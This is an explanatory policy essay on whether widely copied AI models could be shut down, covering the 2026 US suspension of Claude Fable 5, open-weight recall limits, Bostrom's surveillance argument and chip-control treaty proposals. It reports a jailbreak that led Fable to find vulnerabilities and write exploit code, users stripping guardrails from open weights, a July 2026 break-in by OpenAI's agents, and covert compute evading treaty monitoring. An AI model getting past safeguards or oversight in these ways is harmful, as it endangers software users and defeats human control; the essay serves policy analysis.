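# Shutting down widely distributed AI: the global power it would take, and who could be trusted with it

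## What does it mean to shut down an AI tool that many people already hold?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that calculates with them. The weights determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has both parts has the entire working model and can copy it like any other computer file.

Training produces or changes a model's weights. Computers pass enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both require compute, or calculation, which engineers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train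 Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026. The H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would have to run continuously at full speed for more than 180 years to complete that training. Drafters of AI treaties count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Answering a question takes far less compute than training. It can take seconds, and a gaming graphics card is enough for smaller models.

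How a model can be shut down depends on where its weights are stored. A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet without receiving the weights. An open-weight model's developer has published the weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter the model. In the summer of 2026 the United States government showed how quickly it could stop a hosted model.

### A hosted model: Claude Fable 5

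On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to obtain an export licence before sharing either model with any foreign national. Cyber Security News reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it cut off both models for every user but kept its other models available.

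The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit a vulnerability. On 26 June Commerce approved Mythos for a first group of users, which included over 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and customers had Fable back the next day. The controls lasted 18 days by the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though some press accounts say two weeks.

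The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use under US export rules to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau cited two provisions: 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the United States is not known to have used export controls against a particular frontier model before.

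Lawyers disagreed about whether the rules authorised the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible but the facts unclear. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is more sceptical. Section 744.22 deals with users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Fable's users also receive only answers and never see the weights, so it is hard to call this a "release" of the technology. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

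Whatever its legal footing, the order took effect within hours because one company controlled access to the weights. It also cut off more people than its terms required. Tech Policy Press suggests that access to a cloud-hosted capability may be harder to regulate than physical goods or ordinary software, because one model serves thousands or millions of people for many purposes. The June events support this for selective control, since Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners but could easily turn the model off for everybody.

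### An open-weight model: copies without an owner

Suppose the Chinese company Z.ai wanted to withdraw its model GLM-5.3. It could switch off its own hosted service and delete the files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them, and the model would run as well as before. Outside hosting companies would have their copies too. Two such companies, Together and Fireworks, run other developers' open-weight models on their own machines, and Epoch AI has tested earlier Z.ai and Moonshot models through them.

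Altered versions would also survive, and Z.ai would have no list of the people who make them. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them adapt a company's model and pass it on, often after "quantizing" it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the file fits on a smaller computer.

It also could not repair the copies. Anthropic responded to the Fable jailbreak by training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Every Fable user got the new safeguard because every request passes through systems that the provider controls. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anybody install it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026)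 points out that users can also strip the guardrails from their copies.

The export rules applied to Fable have an exception, § 734.7, for software already in wide circulation. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this exception as a plausible defence for Anthropic. Weights that anyone can download would seem to fit it even better.

Anthropic also reports that every other model it tested on the vulnerability Fable had exploited could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Epoch AI lists two other models in that series, K2.5 and K2.6, as open-weight. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed only one source of the ability, and at least one of the remaining sources belongs to a company that the US government does not govern.

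### Five meanings of "shut down"

People who call for shutting down a dangerous AI tool may mean any of five measures, each of which binds a different set of actors.

| What stops | Who has to obey | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new models | AI developers and the owners of large data centres | Every existing model, hosted or downloaded |
| Further publication of weights | Developers, model-sharing sites, anyone who re-uploads a copy | Hosted models and all copies already downloaded |
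| Hosting | Developers that serve their own models, cloud companies, independent hosting firms | Inference on machines that users own |
| Commercial use | Every business that uses a model in its products or its work | Use by individuals for their own purposes |
| Private use | Everyone with a capable computer | Only what people manage to hide |

Each of these measures can be imposed without the others. The June order stopped the hosting of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but did not restrict training. Anthropic has since released further versions of Fable, and it sells *Claude Fable 5.2* through its own platform and three large cloud companies.

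A ban on training would need a compute threshold, because training includes modifying an existing model as well as creating a new one. Few organisations can afford to create a leading model, but modifying one takes far less compute, and hobbyists do it all the time. The treaty drafts propose several thresholds, measured in FLOP.

The publication of AI models is more concentrated than their number suggests. Hugging Face hosts 2.96 million public model repositories, and 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads, according to a summary of its data on news.baeke.info (2026). Pressure on Hugging Face and a few dozen developers would therefore stop most downloads, but it would not affect the copies that people already have and can share.

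A ban on commercial use reaches much further into ordinary life. Greenberg Traurig's advice in June shows the kind of work involved. The firm told clients to find every internal tool, customer system and automated agent that might call the forbidden model, check which foreign employees or contractors could reach it indirectly, reroute the requests and keep records of having done so. The advice covered only two hosted models that had been out for three days. A ban would also take tools away from defenders. During the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

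The rules described so far mostly apply to organisations, which are easy to find and penalise. Enforcing a ban on private use would mean finding out what individuals have on their home computers. Whether such a ban is needed depends on who makes open-weight models, how capable those models are, and how much of that capability is available on a home computer.

### Who makes them, and how far behind they are

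Chinese developers account for the largest share of downloads. Figures for 2025 reproduced by The Decoder attribute 44.2% of downloads of recent models to them, 27.9% to American developers, 13.9% to individual users, and under 3% each to Britain and Germany. China's lead is greater among the biggest models. In almost every month of 2026, according to Hugging Face data, the largest open-weight release from a Chinese developer was larger than any from an American one. American companies still publish weights for some models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which are both on Epoch AI's list.

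An order from Washington alone would miss most of the leading developers, and one from Beijing would miss Google. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that U.S. export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which are the ones nobody can recall.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models, whose weights developers keep private. This was the average lag since January on an index that combines many tests into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

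The lag seems longer for cyber skills, the kind that set off the Fable order. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, measured four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and had found six to ten for earlier models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible, but they don't show that open-weight models are harmless. In a test that Epoch AI published in late October, GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

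If an authority withdraws a hosted model because of what the model can do, on these averages the authority has perhaps four to seven months before somebody publishes weights with a similar ability, unless it can prevent that too. The interval could lengthen if closed developers pull ahead, or shrink through distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's hosted model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this.

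### What a home computer can run

The best open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. Month by month, the largest Chinese releases of 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. Even at four bits per weight, a common level of compression, the biggest takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Holding it would take more than forty of NVIDIA's RTX 5090s, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. A ban on hosting models of this size would remove most people's access to them, since few people own the hardware to run them.

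Smaller models can fit easily on that card. At four bits per weight, a model with 31 billion weights, such as the larger Gemma 4, needs about 16 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025, on a page that Longterm Wiki preserves, that a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

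Figures from 2026 also support this. The hosted edition of Alibaba's February model, Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion weights, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship in May 2025, scores 143.4, a tie given the margins of error. Google's best model in February 2026 scored 156.6, so home users were well behind the frontier but level with where it had been about nine months earlier. Models that run on phones are further behind. Tunguz, a technology investor, claims that a free version of Gemma 4 on a phone now matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, but he compared them on only one programming test.

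If the pattern holds, an ability that only a few hosted models have today will be in published weights within months and on gaming computers in about a year. To suppress it permanently, a government would have to take all five measures in turn, in agreement with other governments, because the developers are in several countries.

That raises two problems. The first is whether any institution could have enough reach to stop people from training, publishing and using a tool that anybody can copy. The second is whether to trust such an institution, which could use its power for other ends. The Fable order already gave some cause for the second worry. Commerce acted against a company by confidential letter, without warning or details of its concern. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models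 for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The two disputes may have been unrelated, but customers who lost access on 12 June had no way to find out.

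## Why would anyone want a power that reaches everyone?

The best-known argument for monitoring what private individuals do with technology is that an invention could let one person kill millions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He discusses biology more often than AI, but his argument covers any widely available tool that few people can be trusted with.

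### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In a thought experiment called "easy nukes", Bostrom supposes that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed students would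 try to guess the reason. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but some would always remain. Eventually, hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. The version of this scenario that Bostrom calls optimistic includes police raids on homes, paid informers and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Three features define the default condition:

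- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

A world can be vulnerable in several ways. "Easy nukes" is a Type 1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. What counts as too easy depends on how much damage they could do. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, but probably not if they could make a pathogen that kills billions. In Type 2a, powerful actors gain a strong incentive to do enormous harm, as the superpowers would have had if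 a nuclear first strike had been safe for the attacker. In Type 2b, very many people each do a little damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type 0 is an accident that even careful people would not foresee, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

Open-weight models are mainly relevant to Type 1, because anyone who downloads them can use all their capabilities. Bostrom classes a reckless race to build superintelligent machines as Type 2a, and that danger is one of the main reasons for the treaty proposals.

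### Four remedies, two of them general

The hypothesis does not mean that civilisation is doomed. Bostrom considers four ways out: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance.

He thinks that halting technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe. He finds it more sensible to slow down dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, but this would mostly delay the danger.

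Bostrom estimates that changing motives would achieve little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker, ten or a thousand, and he treats these as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the possibilities span four orders of magnitude, a factor of two covers about 7.5% of that range.

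Narrower measures have gaps too. Censorship fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available. The threat of punishment does not deter people willing to die.

In principle, preventive policing has none of these gaps. If a state can see what everyone is doing and intervene in time, it doesn't matter which invention is the black ball or why somebody wants to use it. But a country without such policing could serve as a base for attacking all the others, so the policing has to be worldwide. Bostrom compares a state that refuses it, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Global governance would make such states comply and would also deal with the incentives behind Type 2a and 2b. He argues that with both in place, most vulnerabilities would be under control and research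 could safely continue.

To show how far this might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a human "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. Encryption would not protect computer users, because the cameras would record their typing and their screens.

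He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. For eight billion people, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks falling costs may soon make the $140 price possible, but he did not cost an actual design.

### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He does not judge where the overall balance lies, so his claim is weaker than the proposal that critics often take the panopticon to be.

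He also lists dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unusual lives or beliefs. People who know that everything is on record might become bland and cautious. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good, because the regime could forbid any experiment that might show a better way.

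Some passages are harder to read as neutral analysis. In the paper's opening summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that a *general* capacity to handle black balls of the "easy nukes" kind would need real-time worldwide surveillance, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention appears. He also notes that, for his argument, one dominant superpower imposing its will on everyone else would be enough. His defenders rightly insist that both statements are conditional. But the conditions are easy to lose in a political debate, and he spends far longer on the need for such a system than on its dangers, which he says are already well known.

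His argument about timing matters most for present policy. Building a surveillance system would take many years and agreeing on a treaty would take longer, but a black ball might come with only days of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for use by anyone who gained control of the system. As a possible safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system will work.

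### A million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance

Preventing a catastrophe could require very thorough control even if very few people would try to cause one. Suppose that a million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. That averages one catastrophe a year. The chance of a year without any is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%.

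To bring the risk down to 1% a year, an authority would have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Even then, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would again be about 63%. To hold the risk for the whole century to 1%, the authority would have to stop 99.99% of them.

Sotos (2017) used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long civilisations last. If E is the number of actors and P is each one's yearly chance of triggering the disaster, the probability of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). The median survival time is roughly 0.7 / (E × P) years.

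Everything depends on that product, and nobody has measured either part of it.

| People able to cause it | Yearly chance for each | Yearly risk without controls | Attempts to stop for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | none |

Published estimates are just as sensitive. Sotos estimated E by counting the roughly 180,000 people who had authored at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies his formula to that number, with a one-in-a-million chance per person per year of ending civilisation, and calculates that civilisation would last a median of 3.8 years. With 2,755 capable actors and the same chance, the median is 251 years. The 3.8-year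 figure assumes that anyone with a modest publication record in genetics could make a plague that ends civilisation. Sotos offers his count only as a stand-in for the people who could exploit some technique that nobody has yet described.

The formula also assumes that the weapon never fails and that the actors decide independently. A real weapon might well fail, which would lower the risk. Imitation could raise it, since Bostrom expects one successful attack to give other people the idea. Sotos points out that E depends on defences as well as weapons, because good protection reduces the number of people who can do the damage, without anybody having to watch them.

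The authority would also risk imprisoning innocent people. In the main example, it is looking for about one attacker a year among a million capable people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about a thousand for each attacker. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require an error rate of at most one in ten thousand in this example.

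### Is there a trend towards more destructive individuals?

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, soon after Bostrom released the paper. He noted that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers, but said he had never seen a data series showing this for any of them. He later added a 2018 remark by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked at the lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Heavier weapons kill more people, but they also need large support teams.

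This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, which needs only one exceptional discovery. In the "easy nukes" story, the record up to 1933 would have looked reassuring. But if past experience cannot count against Bostrom's hypothesis, it cannot do much to support it either. He writes that the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he never gives that probability.

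Hanson also cites the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". Some unlikely but extreme scenarios call for more government and others for less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He faults Bostrom for looking for new advantages of global governance without looking as hard for new disadvantages.

### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or why. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes about global risks, argues that totalitarianism helps produce such people. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance gradually made societies more totalitarian, it could radicalise some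 of the people it was meant to stop.

The idea is plausible, but the main example is fictional and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. The calculation above gives some sense of when it would matter. If surveillance of the million people stopped 90% of attempts but also tripled the number of attackers, the yearly risk would be 26%. That is higher than the 9.5% expected without the extra attackers, but still much lower than the 63% expected without surveillance. The number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel out a system that stopped 99% of attempts. Radicalisation is therefore a more serious objection to ineffective surveillance, which would oppress people without catching most of the attackers.

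The example also makes reducing the number of attackers look more useful than Bostrom suggests. Halving their number would lower the yearly risk from 63% to 39%. His figure of a 5% or 10% reduction is an average over black balls of very different destructive power, many of which would devastate civilisation whether there were a thousand attackers or five hundred.

Ćirković also proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, rather than treat invention as a blind draw, so that they can find the dangerous ones before anybody develops them. He presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's remedies, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary.

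### Could inventions protect people instead?

Even if research produces a technology that could destroy civilization, it may also produce defenses against it. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems might protect people from an engineered virus without anyone watching them. Some defenders of open technological progress argue that faster progress is safer because it shortens the wait between a dangerous invention and its remedy. They add that a regulator with poor foresight would delay remedies along with weapons.

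One answer is that a defence has to be deployed as well as invented. An attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people all over the world. Even if a weapon and its remedy were invented on the same day, the weapon might well be ready first. Defenders of Bostrom also reply that a technology ordinary defences can handle is not a black ball by his definition. This is correct, but it leaves open whether any real technology meets the definition, which has to be settled case by case.

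### Does present AI fit the argument?

An AI model could create a Type 1 vulnerability by giving many more people the skills to make a weapon, or by making each attempt more likely to succeed. Researchers have directly tested how AI affects such skills in biology.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type commonly used in gene therapy. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people judging the results did not know who had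 used AI.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI users succeeding at anywhere from about a quarter of the others' rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other measures were somewhat more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of AI users succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and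 recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A 1.4-fold gain is far smaller than the vulnerable world argument requires. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were one in a thousand, that gain would raise it to 1.4 in a thousand, and the top of the range would raise it to only 2.6 in a thousand. The expected number of catastrophes would have to rise a thousandfold to reach the 63% risk in the main example.

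The trial is also a rough guide to what people can do with AI at home today, because the best models that run on a gaming graphics card now score about as well on general tests as a leading hosted model from mid-2025. General tests do not measure laboratory biology, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the models now on home computers would not enable many novices to build a virus.

This result is only partly reassuring. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and models that run on home computers will keep improving. The participants were beginners, so the trial does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who starts much closer to success. A determined group could also work for longer than eight weeks. But real attackers would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, while the participants could order from a stocked inventory.

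Computer attacks fit the argument better in one respect, because many people already want to carry them out and AI does seem to make them easier, as Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox suggests. Bostrom sees a similarity between the motives of malicious hackers and those of people who would use easy nuclear weapons. But computer attacks also fit the argument less well because they are dramatically less destructive, as he notes. A browser flaw can cause a lot of theft and disruption without killing anywhere near 15% of the world's population. The browser's maker can also fix the flaw, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

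On this evidence, AI that individuals can run today is not a black ball. The case for a worldwide power over it has to rest on what later models may do and on Bostrom's point about timing, which has some force here. If a hosted model turned out to give novices a workable way to cause a pandemic, governments might have only months before someone published the weights of a model with the same ability, and international agreements usually take years.

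Preparing for that possibility could begin with narrower measures than watching everyone. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not own the machines themselves, and that laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. These controls would work whichever model an attacker had downloaded. They also apply at a stage where the novices in the trial struggled, and where those with AI were no better than the others at requesting the right materials.

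## What would an international authority have to control?

Two detailed proposals for an international agreement on AI start with controlling the supply of specialised chips, the nearest equivalent to a few closely watched DNA suppliers. Both focus mainly on the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, and give less attention to what one person might do with a downloaded model. This affects which of the five kinds of shutdown they would achieve.

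### Why the proposals start with chips

Few companies can design a leading AI chip, among them NVIDIA in the United States and Huawei in China. Only a few factories can make one, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), observes that all these firms are in the United States, in China or in countries that depend heavily on one of the two. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a rule, they could impose it on nearly the whole supply by instructing a few companies.

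The chips are also expensive and hard to hide. An H100 costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, so buyers leave orders and customer records behind. Most of the chips are in huge data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on the lessons of arms control, notes that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require their owners to hand over logs of what the computers did. Tracking chips has an advantage over looking for suspicious buildings, because developers are learning to link distant data centres to work as one.

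The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, gives a more basic reason, which is that developers cannot do without compute and will probably need more of it as AI systems become more capable. This applies much more to training than to inference, so an authority that controls large groups of chips has strong control over the creation of new models but weak control over the use of existing ones.

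### MIRI's agreement: stop training larger models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the stricter plan, an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The paper was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and that it could cause human extinction.

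The United States and China would lead the coalition, but every country would have to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to do so.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

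Several open-weight models already in wide use are above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the limit. The agreement would not withdraw these models, but it would ban training any more on that scale. Nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, on the grounds that setting it too high could be disastrous.

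To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At the H100's nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week to reach 10²². Real training runs are slower, but the owner of a small cluster could still secretly do one that required approval. Breaking the outright ban would take years or many such clusters combined.

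Developers also improve finished models through post-training, for example by teaching them to reason through problems or use software. The draft agreement sets a separate limit for this, but ordinary tinkering would probably stay legal. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Someone adapting a model with 31 billion weights could therefore train it on more than 50 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP.

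Limits on compute alone would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. It would exempt specialised work such as self-driving cars.

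Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check the training runs between the two limits for unfamiliar algorithms, which would be evidence of forbidden research. This part of the agreement goes well beyond hardware, since governments would police what some scientists may study. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that this case is an exception.

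Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If a government or company seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues do not specify those means but compare them with past interventions against violations of arms-control agreements. States have gone as far as bombing nuclear reactors, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981.

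Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, so they also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Plan A: keep training, under joint inspection

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would let AI development continue more slowly. It has six co-authors, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this policy, which it calls "Plan A", but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Much of the public explanation of the plan's chip rules comes from Alexander, who did some of the writing but chose not to be a co-author.

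The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then look for the existing ones. The biggest data centres are easy to find, and sales records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would lead to most of the other chips. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would move these chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each could send inspectors to the other's sites. Most chips would not have to move far, because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is already in large data centres that countries could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about the plan.

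Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would verify that it was doing so, rather than a single world regulator overseeing them all.

Companies could then keep training new models up to a capability ceiling, which the United States and China would raise together. In the story, progress speeds up in the early 2030s and pauses in the middle of the decade, when AI reaches about the level of the most brilliant humans. Those systems then work on how to make more powerful ones safe.

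Alexander gives several reasons for not simply stopping, one of which is that arms-control agreements tend to break down. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after fifty years, the race would resume where it had left off. During the delay, technology would keep improving, and somebody might be training a secret model on the missing 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

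MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree sharply about how much hidden compute is tolerable. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the world has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and a covert project has about 500,000 of them. At nominal speed, those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it expects the open projects to have vastly more compute and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

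MIRI is right that half a million hidden chips are far too many if a certain amount of compute is enough to build something catastrophic. Plan A's relative measure makes more sense if the main danger is that one country gains a lead over everyone else. The estimate of more than a decade is also less certain than it sounds. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them.

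Either government could halt work at the inspected data centres at any time. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) says that cryptographic software in the chips would eventually make this possible, with cruder kill switches used until the software is ready. The AI Futures Project calls the aim "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine that neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

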